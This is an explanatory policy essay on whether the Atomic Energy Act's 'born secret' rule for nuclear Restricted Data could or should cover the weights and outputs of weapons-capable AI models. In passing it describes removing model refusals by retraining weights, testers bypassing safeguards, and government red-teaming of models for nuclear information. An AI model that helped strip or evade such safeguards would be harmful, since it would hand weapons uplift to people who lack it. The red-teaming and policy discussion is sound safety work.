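# Born-secret classification as a model for governing weapons-capable AI models

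## What born-secret classification is and why it is proposed for AI

Born-secret classification is a rule of United States law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, whoever that person is. A physicist at a government weapons laboratory, an engineer at a private company and a student working from library books can each produce a legal secret just by working something out, even if they have never seen a classified document. The rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act, where the term for this information is Restricted Data.

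Since about 2025, a small number of researchers have asked whether born-secret classification should extend to AI models that could help people build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Under such a regime, the weights of these models would be secret by statute as soon as they existed. The company that trained a model could keep its weights only if its staff had security clearances and its buildings met government standards. Most of the idea comes from one old and unusual law, which works differently from ordinary classification.

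### Two kinds of secrecy

Most American secrets start out as ordinary information. They are "born in the open", as the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson put it in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Under an executive order, such information becomes secret only when an official with the authority to classify it decides that disclosure would harm national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. It then stays secret until someone with the proper authority releases it.

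Congress defined Restricted Data by subject. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Unlike ordinary information, which stays open unless officials classify it, everything within this subject is secret from the start and stays secret until officials release it.

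Another difference matters more for AI companies. Ordinary classification covers the government's own information, but private people can create Restricted Data, deliberately or by accident. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point this out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and add that no court has settled whether applying the rule to privately created information is constitutional. Under ordinary classification, an official could not classify a company's privately developed model just because they thought it too dangerous. People who want secrecy law to cover such a model therefore look to the nuclear rule.

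The rule dates back to the Second World War, when physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding their papers for fear of helping a German bomb project. Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into permanent law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also moved the weapons programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 revision allowed private industry to build nuclear power and kept the born-secret rule.

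### Weights, copies and uplift

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release their models, defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's answers, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, including training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

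Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as effectively opaque to human observers, so a censor cannot redact the weapons information in a model file as they could in a written report. In practice, a government that wanted to keep one dangerous ability secret would have to keep the whole file secret, along with the model's harmless and useful abilities.

Many of the leading American companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. These companies can filter answers, cut off a suspicious user, or replace the model overnight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer can do none of these things to the downloaded copies. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are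 out. Anyone who has the weights can make more copies, and the weights are a list of numbers with no built-in way for the developer to disable them remotely.

Theft may do less damage than publication, because a state that steals model weights has good reason to keep them to itself. But the owner cannot get a stolen copy back either, and may never learn that it exists. By contrast, governments can count plutonium and notice when some is missing.

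How much a lost copy of a model matters depends on uplift, the added ability to build a weapon that the model gives a person or state compared with what they could do without it. A model that recites a public textbook gives none, however alarming its answer looks, and a model that would greatly help a novice might be useless to a state laboratory. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. A model that did the same would have given little uplift to Phillips, but perhaps a good deal to someone who knew less physics. Legislators have begun to use the word in this sense. A draft incident-reporting bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) refers to models "providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities". A model that gives significant uplift towards nuclear, biological or chemical weapons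 is a weapons-capable model.

### Three claims that share a name

People who apply the phrase "born secret" to AI may mean that the Atomic Energy Act already covers some models, that Congress should create a similar category for the weights of weapons-capable models, or that the government should classify AI research itself. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Zhang and Henderson argue that, under existing law, the weights of an open model might be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public could retrieve. If a developer can stop its model from giving out that information, perhaps only the outputs would be covered. Their argument covers only nuclear information, because the Act does not deal with pathogens or chemical agents. They do not advocate the rule, but they ask the government for clear thresholds and guidance to developers. They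 end by asking whether limits on information are the right tool, since Phillips designed his bomb without a language model.

Almost no one has publicly supported creating a new statutory category, which would also cover biological and chemical weapons, and no one appears to have published a draft of such a law. The closest proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It uses the control of weapons of mass destruction as a precedent and argues that states should protect the weights of the most advanced systems from rogue actors, much as they protect other sensitive information. It calls for better security but stops well short of proposing a law that would make a company's model weights a state secret as soon as training ends.

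The US government has mostly turned to other policies. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it judges too dangerous. A White House executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of "covered models" before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that a classified threshold determines which models count. Models that meet the threshold remain unclassified.

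The statutory category is also harder to write than it sounds. Restricted Data is defined by subject matter, so a crude bomb design that would never work is as secret as a good one, and nobody has to run an experiment to classify it. Uplift depends on a model's effects, so someone has to measure it before anyone knows whether the law applies, which means the model would not quite be secret from birth.

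The main legal study of classifying AI research is *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Mark and Scher call research classification a "sound" policy for restricting dangerous AI, though they say they are not endorsing it as a priority. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent, comparing chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. They also conclude that no agency has the power to impose such a policy today, so Congress would have to legislate.

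The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also cites the 1946 Act as precedent. Under the treaty, an international body would sort research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out. A weapons physicist with a clearance can work on Restricted Data, but no clearance would allow a researcher to do the prohibited work. The provision most like the nuclear rule is a smaller one, which would have each country set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

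Secrecy for research would also be harder to enforce than secrecy for weights. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 ways of checking compliance with research limits, from whistleblower rewards to the review of papers before publication. He reports an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight high-end Nvidia chips supply. He judges clusters of that size to be effectively undetectable. A frontier model's weights, by contrast, are first produced in a well-known company's data centre. Support for research limits is also narrow. Scher is an author of all three works, and he and his treaty co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their main worry is a superintelligence that escapes human control, with weapons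 uplift second.

### The case for secrecy

Few people have argued for a born-secret category for weights, so the case for it has to come largely from arguments for related policies. Its supporters would probably begin with theft. A company guards its weights like any other trade secret, until more security would cost it more than it saves. But the harm from a stolen weapons-capable model falls mostly on people who are not shareholders, so a company following its own interest will protect its weights too little. Classification would set the level of protection by law. Members of the U.S. Congress are already worried about this, and the findings of H.R. 8283, a House bill, discuss the unauthorised acquisition of American models' capabilities, including their weights.

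One objection is that clearances do not stop leaks. Mark and Scher cite Jack Teixeira, the guardsman who leaked Top Secret documents on the war in Ukraine that spread through Discord chat rooms in 2023. An article in Just Security also notes that a foreign adversary may be able to extract controlled technical information without stealing the weights, by using the public version of the model. Classifying the weights would not prevent this unless the government also limited who could use the model or what they could ask.

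Another reason for the proposal is that a developer can publish a model before any official has reviewed it, perhaps a day after training ends. If restrictions depend on a government decision, that decision may come too late, and it cannot undo the release. Zhang and Henderson make this point about open models that might contain Restricted Data. The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, has recorded a related argument from those who favour restricting weights, that keeping some models trained on biological data out of general circulation might make biological weapons harder to produce. A rule that applies from creation avoids the timing problem because it binds the developer before anyone in government knows there is anything to protect.

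Supporters would also argue that a legal duty is better than a voluntary promise, because a company can revise its own safety policy when a competitor pulls ahead but cannot revise a federal statute. Mark and Scher regard the safety policies published by OpenAI and Anthropic as useful but incomplete templates for regulators. They also cite press reports from 2025 that xAI had failed to produce a safety report it had promised and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one.

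This last argument is sound, but it supports binding law in general, since a licence would also create a legal duty. The "approval regulation" that Mark and Scher analyse alongside research classification would make developers prove a model safe before releasing it, which also answers most of the worry about timing. But a licence to release would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a server and stealing a model that its developer never meant to release. Theft is therefore the strongest argument for secrecy in particular, though leaks and public access are the strongest replies to it.

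The nuclear record is limited evidence that secrecy would work for AI. Mark and Scher note that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing one. But they allow that the contribution of secrecy "may be indirect", because building a bomb takes materials that the public cannot get. The barriers to AI development are much lower. A leak of weights is therefore more serious than a leak of most nuclear documents, and secrecy would have to work without the added protection that scarce uranium and plutonium have provided.

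Officials still make the nuclear comparison. In June 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*. He also accused American adversaries of trying to steal the country's advances. Earlier that month the government had used an export control, a rule normally aimed at sales and transfers to foreigners, to make Anthropic cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Ratcliffe spoke, it had eased the restriction only partly, and only for Mythos 5. His remark is good evidence of the mood among national security officials but poor evidence of support for a born-secret law. Reports of the speech don't mention him proposing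 one, and he seems to have meant that the models are themselves like weapons, not that they help people build nuclear ones.

The orders to Anthropic came with very little explanation, and critics called them a de facto licensing scheme. A supporter of born-secret law could cite this as a reason for a statute with a published definition. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wants Congress to legislate, but it proposes a power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosures and access to the courts. A born-secret rule would do nearly the opposite, making secrecy automatic and keeping it in place until an official decides otherwise.

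## How the Atomic Energy Act controls secrets created outside government

A born-secret law for AI would probably start from the few sections of the Atomic Energy Act that deal with secrecy. Section 11y defines Restricted Data. Sections 141 to 146 cover who may see it and how it stops being secret, sections 224 to 227 define the crimes, and section 232 lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. Congress wrote these sections for the Atomic Energy Commission, and the text still gives most of the powers to "the Commission", although the Department of Energy has held them since 1977.

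### The definition and its one exit

Section 11y covers "all data concerning" nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material for energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the only exclusion is for information that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 142. Congress made no exception for harmless information. The word "design" is also broad. In the copy of the Act on CustomsMobile, an unofficial site, it includes drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind that information.

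Information can therefore leave the Restricted Data category only through Section 142. The section requires the Energy Department to decide from time to time which Restricted Data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then to declassify it. The department must also continuously review the whole category. If the information relates mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to its release, and the President decides if the two departments cannot agree.

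The "undue risk" test allows some risk, so officials can weigh the benefits of publishing information against the danger. The 1946 Act was stricter, letting the commission release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" the common defence and security. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, part of an Oak Ridge National Laboratory history of classification, Arvin Quist (2002) concludes that Congress changed the wording in 1954 so that more information would be released.

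### What changed in 1954

The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator McMahon introduced in December 1945, left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". A witness told the Senate committee that in his experience basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Congress dropped the distinction and controlled nearly everything. Model weights pose a harder version of this problem because nobody can redact them.

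The 1946 rule was also less intrusive than it sounds, because almost nobody outside government was in a position to create nuclear secrets. As Quist explains, the government controlled everything from uranium mining to the finished weapons and owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country, so most atomic information originated in its facilities. By contrast, private firms often developed conventional weapons technology and then tried to sell it to the government, which had to take a positive step to classify it. Frontier AI looks much more like the conventional case, which is a real weakness in the nuclear analogy.

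In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and President Eisenhower also wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new Act changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly. It added weapon "design" by name and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" to cover fusion fuel as well. Congress made larger changes to the Act's purpose. Besides loosening the declassification test, it added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to its reasons for spreading nuclear information.

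The Atomic Energy Act did not expressly let companies see Restricted Data for commercial purposes. The Atomic Energy Commission had allowed limited access since 1951 through joint study groups with industry, and there were eighteen teams by the end of 1954. In April 1955 it used its administrative powers to create the broader Access Permit Program. The program's rules are still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on access permits. A permit holder can use Restricted Data on the civil uses of atomic energy in its own business.

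An access permit does not replace clearances for the people involved. Section 145 sets the standard for clearances, which Quist reports as a finding that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". The commission also introduced a limited "L" clearance for less sensitive information alongside the full "Q" clearance. A company that needs weapons information usually has to get it through government work, because weapons are not a civil use. An access permit would therefore do little to help an AI company worried about bomb-design information in its model.

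### Lesser categories

Section 142 also lets officials move information into a less strictly controlled category. Some Restricted Data mainly concerns how the armed forces use nuclear weapons, such as where they store them and how many they have. If the Energy and Defense Departments agree that ordinary defence security can adequately protect this information, it becomes Formerly Restricted Data, and military staff can read it with their military clearances. The name confuses even people who handle these documents, because the information is still secret.

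Until 2013, the government could not return information from the Formerly Restricted Data category to Restricted Data. In August 2011 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, wrote to Congress that some of this information contained sensitive design information that needed the stricter protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reports that an official in his department had already told an advisory board that the category held "some of the most sensitive design information". Congress agreed to the change in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013, which became law in January 2013.

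The Departments of Energy and Defense can now return design information to the Restricted Data category if the practical need that led them to remove it has faded, the stricter category suits it better, and the move serves national security. Congress gave the Department of Energy a similar power, shared with the Director of National Intelligence, over information on foreign nuclear programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* points out that the public can see neither category, so outsiders cannot see the change. Steven Aftergood, who followed the bill for the federation, hoped it would eventually help to abolish Formerly Restricted Data. In *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, Aftergood (2012) suggested that officials could restore the most sensitive material to the stricter category, declassify the least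 sensitive, and turn the rest into ordinary classified information.

The reform dealt with information that had stayed secret. Information that had been fully declassified was a harder problem, because officials understood the Act to bar them from classifying Restricted Data again once they had declassified it. Between 1955 and 1978 the government declassified a great deal, partly to help the reactor industry, and some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the alarm.

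Congress responded in 1981 by adding section 148, which created a category called unclassified controlled nuclear information. It lets the Department of Energy limit the spread of certain unclassified material, including facility designs, security measures and weapons information that used to be secret. The department can do this only if it reasonably expects disclosure to do significant harm by making illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. A later amendment confined the power to defence programmes. The Code of Federal Regulations still includes an "adverse effect test" in *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*.

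Under the rules that Quist describes, this category covers only government information and excludes documents already in wide circulation, which may limit its appeal to someone who wants a milder control on weights than secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over "safeguards information", which Congress granted in 1980, is a closer precedent. It protects reactor operators' security plans, which are unclassified and usually not owned by the government. However, it restricts what a company can reveal about its own defences and does not cover the company's product.

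### Crimes and injunctions

The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depend heavily on what the person intended or should have realised. The table draws on the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*.

| Section | Who and what | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Anyone who communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation | Life in prison, or a term of years, a $100,000 fine or both |
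| 224(b) | Anyone who communicates it | Reason to believe someone will use the data to do either of those things | Ten years, a $50,000 fine or both |
| 225 | Anyone who acquires it | The same intent as in 224(a) | The same as in 224(a) |
| 226 | Anyone who removes, alters or destroys documents used in certain nuclear work | The same intent as in 224(a) | Life in prison, or a term of years, a $20,000 fine or both |
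| 227 | Present or former government employees, contractors, licensees and their staff, who tell an unauthorised person; also anyone who conspires to pass on or receive the data | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient has no right to it | A $12,500 fine |

Intent depends on what the person wanted. A spy who sells a design to a foreign government has intent, and before 1969 could have faced the death penalty. "Reason to believe" depends on what the person had grounds to expect, so someone who wishes no harm to anybody can be guilty. Under either standard, the government does not have to show harm to the United States, because an advantage to "any foreign nation", including an ally, is enough. Section 224 applies to people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully", which includes private creators as well as thieves and government staff.

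Section 227 is much milder and mostly concerns insiders. It carries no prison term and does not require the offender to expect harm or foreign advantage. A contractor's employee who carelessly told an uncleared friend something could break it if the employee knew that the information was Restricted Data and that the friend was not entitled to hear it. A private person who did the same would commit a crime only if the stricter test in section 224 were met.

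Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, if the department judges that someone has broken the Act or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a court for an order to stop them. The department must make a showing to the court, which can grant a temporary or permanent order. The order can also be based on a breach of the department's regulations or orders, so it covers more than the crimes in the table. According to Quist, the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against an uncooperative private party only once, in the 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

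### The Energy Department's rules for private creators

The department's rules for applying the Act, in Part 1045 of its regulations, are less strict than "secret from birth" suggests. They apply to anyone, inside or outside government, who generates information that might be Restricted Data. According to the *Introduction* to the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the statutory definition is "presumed classified" until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an initial decision about it.

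The director can confirm that information is secret only if its subject matches and its unauthorised release can "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk". The second condition comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, whose initials stand for Restricted Data, Formerly Restricted Data and a category for foreign nuclear programmes. The director considers seven criteria, including whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help a foreign state or terrorists, and whether publication would benefit public debate or the economy. The director cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials also cannot classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

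The director starts from a set of presumptions before weighing these points. Basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is presumed unclassified, as is most civilian reactor technology. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, weapon vulnerabilities, and critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed secret.

Quist doubted that the Act gave officials the discretion assumed by an earlier version of the "significant doubt" rule. Congress had already made the information secret, he argued, so the director could only decide whether it fell within the definition. Any further judgement about risk belonged to declassification, under section 142. If he is right, a privately produced calculation that officials have not examined is secret even where the department would probably have released it.

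In practice, the department makes an exception for most new methods of separating isotopes, which could be used to enrich uranium. Quist describes a long-standing procedure under which researchers could work on these methods openly, and secrecy began only when the work showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. This procedure may be the closest nuclear precedent for a rule on AI models, because it depends on what a technology can do and requires someone to notice when it can do it.

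Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that a person generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must also publish a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice need not give any details. The department first used this procedure in June 2001, for a laser method of enriching uranium.

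These requirements protect private people from a junior official's opinion, but they make it less clear when secrecy begins. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) allowed the department to "classify RD which is privately generated", as though the data was already Restricted Data and the signature confirmed it. The current rule allows the department to classify privately generated information "as RD", which reads more as though the signature creates the status. The Act has not changed on this point, and a regulation cannot repeal a statute, so a careful lawyer would still tell a client to treat covered work as secret before anyone had signed.

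### A physicist without a clearance

Suppose a physicist at a small college, with no clearance or government funding, uses published textbooks to work out something about the design of nuclear weapons. Under the text of the Act, her result is Restricted Data as soon as she has it, even though she may not know this and the government does not know about her. Under the regulations, the result is presumed classified, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to sign a final decision on whether it is.

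Whether they would sign depends on what she has found. The presumption favours her if the result is ordinary theoretical physics, but goes against her if it concerns how materials behave in a nuclear explosion and is of little use except to weapon designers. Even then, the seven criteria might help her, for example if other knowledgeable people could easily work out the same result.

She would have trouble finding this out for herself. The department's classification guides list in detail what is secret, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* requires agencies to limit them to people with a need to know, even when the guides are unclassified. If she published the result, a friend at a weapons laboratory could not confirm to her that it was right or that it was secret. She could write to the Office of Classification, which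 says it will try to answer questions about its rules within 60 days and forbids retribution for asking. But a useful letter would have to describe the calculation, so she might be mailing a nuclear secret. It would be more sensible to ask, without giving details, how to send it securely.

If the Secretary did sign a decision, the researcher could lose the right to keep her own work. Quist notes that the Act does not forbid anyone to create Restricted Data, but that its creator might lack the clearance or the "need to know" required to possess it. However, simple possession is not among the crimes in the table. Burning her notes would not be a crime under section 226 either, because she does not intend to harm the country and the notes are not used in the government-backed or special-material work that the section protects.

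Sharing the result is riskier. If she explained it to an American colleague over dinner, with no reason to think it would go further, she would probably not break section 224. Section 227 would not cover her unless she had once worked for the government, a nuclear licensee or a contractor, though a student job at a national laboratory years ago might count. Putting the calculation online would be much riskier, because a prosecutor would argue that anyone who publishes weapons information where every government can read it has reason to believe one of them will use it. Her best answer would be that the calculation was too elementary to help any of them. Section 223 has a general offence for breaches with no specific penalty, but the prosecutor would have to identify the provision or rule she had broken.

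If the department learned in time that she was about to give a conference talk, it could ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction. This is perhaps the most effective tool against someone like her, because the court could stop the talk without a jury first deciding what she had reason to believe.

Her work could become public if the Secretary declined to classify it, or if the director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security later declassified it using the same seven criteria. The Defense Department would have to join the decision to declassify if the information mainly concerned the military use of weapons. Like any member of the public, she could propose declassification in writing, but she would have to send the proposal securely if the department counted her as someone with access to Restricted Data. Only people with access can formally challenge a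 classification, so it is unclear whether she could.

Restricted Data has no expiry date, and the rules forbid declassifying it automatically, although officials review the classification guides at least every five years. The Code of Federal Regulations also excludes it from the procedure that lets members of the public request a review of ordinary classified documents. If a foreign physicist published the same information, it would not automatically be declassified. The Department of Energy would consider declassifying it only if the disclosure was authoritative or credible enough, and meanwhile department staff could not comment on whether the foreign paper was correct.

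### What a law on AI would copy

The Act's most important feature for AI policy is that it covers private creators, because companies make the weights. The scheme Mark and Scher outline for AI research would also cover them, but without automatic secrecy. Certain agencies would have authority to classify different kinds of research, which would become secret only after an official acted.

The nuclear rule is distinctive because it covers information automatically, and that feature would be harder to copy than the others. Even in the nuclear field, where the definition is based on subject matter, the Department of Energy relies on presumptions, criteria and the Secretary's signature to decide what the rule means for a private person. Under a similar rule for AI model weights, a developer would need to know that a model was covered before any official had looked at it. That is hard when the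 detailed list of secrets is itself restricted, as it is in the department's guides.

The "reason to believe" offence would fit the publication of weights quite well, since a developer who posts them publicly knows that foreign governments can download them. The insider offence would need more work. It would have to cover employees of AI developers, many of whom have never held a government contract, and its maximum fine of $12,500 would deter few of them. Congress would also have to decide whether an employee who moved weights to an unapproved server had "communicated" them.

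An injunction could stop a release that the government knew was coming, but it would be useless once the weights were uploaded. This limit matters more for weights than for the physicist's talk, because people can use a downloaded model without understanding it. A statute that relied on injunctions would probably need to require notice to the government before release, a duty the Atomic Energy Act does not explicitly impose on private persons.

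A single declassifying authority would give companies one place to ask for release. The Energy Department can do this for nuclear information because it runs the weapons laboratories and knows what is still sensitive. No agency has comparable knowledge across nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so Congress would have to create one or require several departments to agree, as it already does for information about the military use of nuclear weapons. Under that arrangement, the President settles disagreements, but there is no deadline for a decision.

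## Whether the Atomic Energy Act already covers some AI models

Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might already cover AI models that can produce nuclear information, in which case Congress would not need a new law for that information. A developer may be communicating Restricted Data if its chatbot gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, even if the model assembled them from public sources. Zhang and Henderson think the weights of an open model may also be secret, but perhaps not those of a closed model with effective filters. An open model's weights may have been secret since training put the nuclear information in them, though perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would count. They also suggest that a developer's own warnings about weapons risks could help the government show that the developer had "reason to believe" someone would use the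 information to harm the United States.

Few other people have analyzed in print whether the Atomic Energy Act already covers some AI models. Mark and Scher use the Act only as a precedent for new legislation. The Energy Department does not appear to have taken a public position, and no court seems to have considered the question.

### Outputs built from public sources

Zhang and Henderson make a fairly strong case that the Act can cover model outputs. Its definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on its subjects, with no exception for data produced by a machine. They rely on the 1979 case over the hydrogen bomb article, in which the government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts nobody had previously disclosed together. Language models also routinely combine scattered facts.

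*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, describes similar tests for other weapons, which the Law Reform Institute ran on models from four leading American developers. With help from an expert who used to analyse which items fall under the military export rules, the testers asked plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The military export rules also cover far more than nuclear weapons, so the tests are only indirect evidence that a model could produce Restricted Data.

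Most of what a model can tell a user about nuclear weapons is probably already public. An answer that repeats a declassified report isn't Restricted Data. For any other answer, a company would have to predict whether the Department of Energy would consider it Restricted Data before the model finished generating it.

Models also make things up. An invented bomb design would still fall within the definition, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone had reason to expect it to benefit a foreign government. The Act therefore probably covers only a fairly small group of outputs, those that combine public facts into something that works and that officials would still want to keep secret. A developer without access to the department's classification guides has no reliable way to recognise these outputs.

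### Whether weights are "data concerning" weapons

A model's weights are certainly data, but it is much less clear that they are data "concerning" the design of nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act's sense. One argument that they are compares the weights to an encrypted blueprint, which is still a blueprint even though nobody can read it without the key. On this view, a well-chosen question works like a key to the model. But an encrypted blueprint decodes into one document, while the same weights also produce recipes, contracts and homework help. Covering the weights on this basis would mean reading "concerning" to include a file that relates to almost every subject.

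Zhang and Henderson make a narrower suggestion, that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. This would solve this problem if developers could find those weights, but they currently can't do so nearly as precisely as a criminal law requires.

How the model acquired its ability also matters. If a leaked weapons report ended up in the training data and the model can recite it, the weights work much like a copy of the report, and the department would have good reason to call them Restricted Data. But if the developer trained the model only on public physics, and it can work out a similar design after hours of reasoning, the design doesn't exist until someone asks for it. A talented physics graduate might have the same ability, and nobody considers the graduate Restricted Data. Treating the ability to derive a secret as a record of it could also make a good university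 library secret.

Export law offers a partial analogy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses when someone has "released" controlled technology to a foreigner. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. Its rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can, with effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. So regulators have distinguished between giving someone information and giving them something from which they could extract it. But those limits are written into the export rules, and the Atomic Energy Act has nothing similar. A court that took "all data" literally could reach the opposite conclusion.

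The government's own models would be the easiest case. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that the national laboratories hold decades of archived scientific data that could help train AI, and that Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers. If a weapons laboratory trained a model further on Restricted Data, the Department of Energy would almost certainly, and with good reason, treat the resulting weights as secret, because secret information had gone into them. Zhang and Henderson's harder cases are models that were never trained on secret information.

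They recognise part of this difficulty. They want government tests to cover AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools and doing their own research. They do not settle when that kind of synthesis becomes "born classified".

### Filters on closed models

The distinction between open and closed models makes practical sense, but it doesn't fit the definition of Restricted Data very well. A classified blueprint is still classified when its owner locks it in a safe. If the weights of an open model are Restricted Data, the weights of an identical model on a company's server should be too, whatever filter the company puts in front of them.

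The filter matters more for criminal liability. Section 224 punishes people who communicate Restricted Data, and a company whose filter works hasn't communicated any to the user. Since the Act doesn't make simple possession a crime, the company could probably keep running the model. But companies also copy weights to data centres that other firms may own, and they give engineers access to them. If the weights were Restricted Data, either might count as communicating them. A developer with an Energy Department contract might also have to consider the milder insider offence in section 227.

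It is also unclear how good a filter would have to be. Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous", and Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past them more than 70 percent of the time. A rule covering only models with imperfect filters would probably cover every model.

### Who communicates, and what the government must prove

When a user asks a closed model for secret information, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. According to a Just Security article, this is the case under export controls because the developer decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Under the civil export rules, a developer can be liable even if the user tricked the model.

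The crimes in the Atomic Energy Act depend on what the accused intended or had reason to expect. A company whose user got around its safeguards has a decent defence. The user may not, because acquiring Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States is a crime under section 225. The company could also argue that the model is a tool, like a calculator, and that the user created the data. If that were right, however, the company would be storing the user's Restricted Data in its chat logs.

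Someone who downloads an open-weight model can question it on their own computer without anyone else's involvement, so the developer hasn't communicated the answers to anyone. The developer can only have communicated Restricted Data if the weights themselves were Restricted Data when it posted them. The claim that weights can be Restricted Data is the most doubtful part of Zhang and Henderson's argument.

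A prosecutor would also have to prove the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson point to Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models were now substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also note that the judge in the 1979 case seemed to assume the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown the information could do harm.

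Neither point would help a prosecutor much. The judge was deciding whether to grant a civil injunction, and Zhang and Henderson accept that his ruling isn't binding. In a criminal trial, the government would have to prove "reason to believe" beyond reasonable doubt. Anthropic's statement was about the direction of the whole field, so it is weak evidence that the company knew a particular model could reveal a particular secret. Treating general warnings as strong evidence would also put the most candid developers at the greatest risk. A failed government test would be far better evidence. A developer would find it hard to plead ignorance if it published a model's weights after federal specialists had told it that the model was revealing weapons information.

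Developers probably face more risk from subpoenas and court orders than from prosecution. Zhang and Henderson say that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs. The Attorney General could also ask a court to block a release, as in the 1979 case. Zhang and Henderson think the Act may already be a "hard stop" for the release of certain models. It could stop an open release that the government knew about in advance, but a court would still have to decide whether the Act covered the weights. Mark and Scher note that since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute.

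### How the government checks models now

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, tests AI models for nuclear content by agreement with their developers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists had been "red teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it as an attacker might. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

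President Biden's 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* directed the Department of Energy to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether models create nuclear or radiological risks. Some of the tests were to use Restricted Data, which makes sense because a tester has to know a secret to recognise it in an answer. It is unclear whether the Trump administration has kept this instruction.

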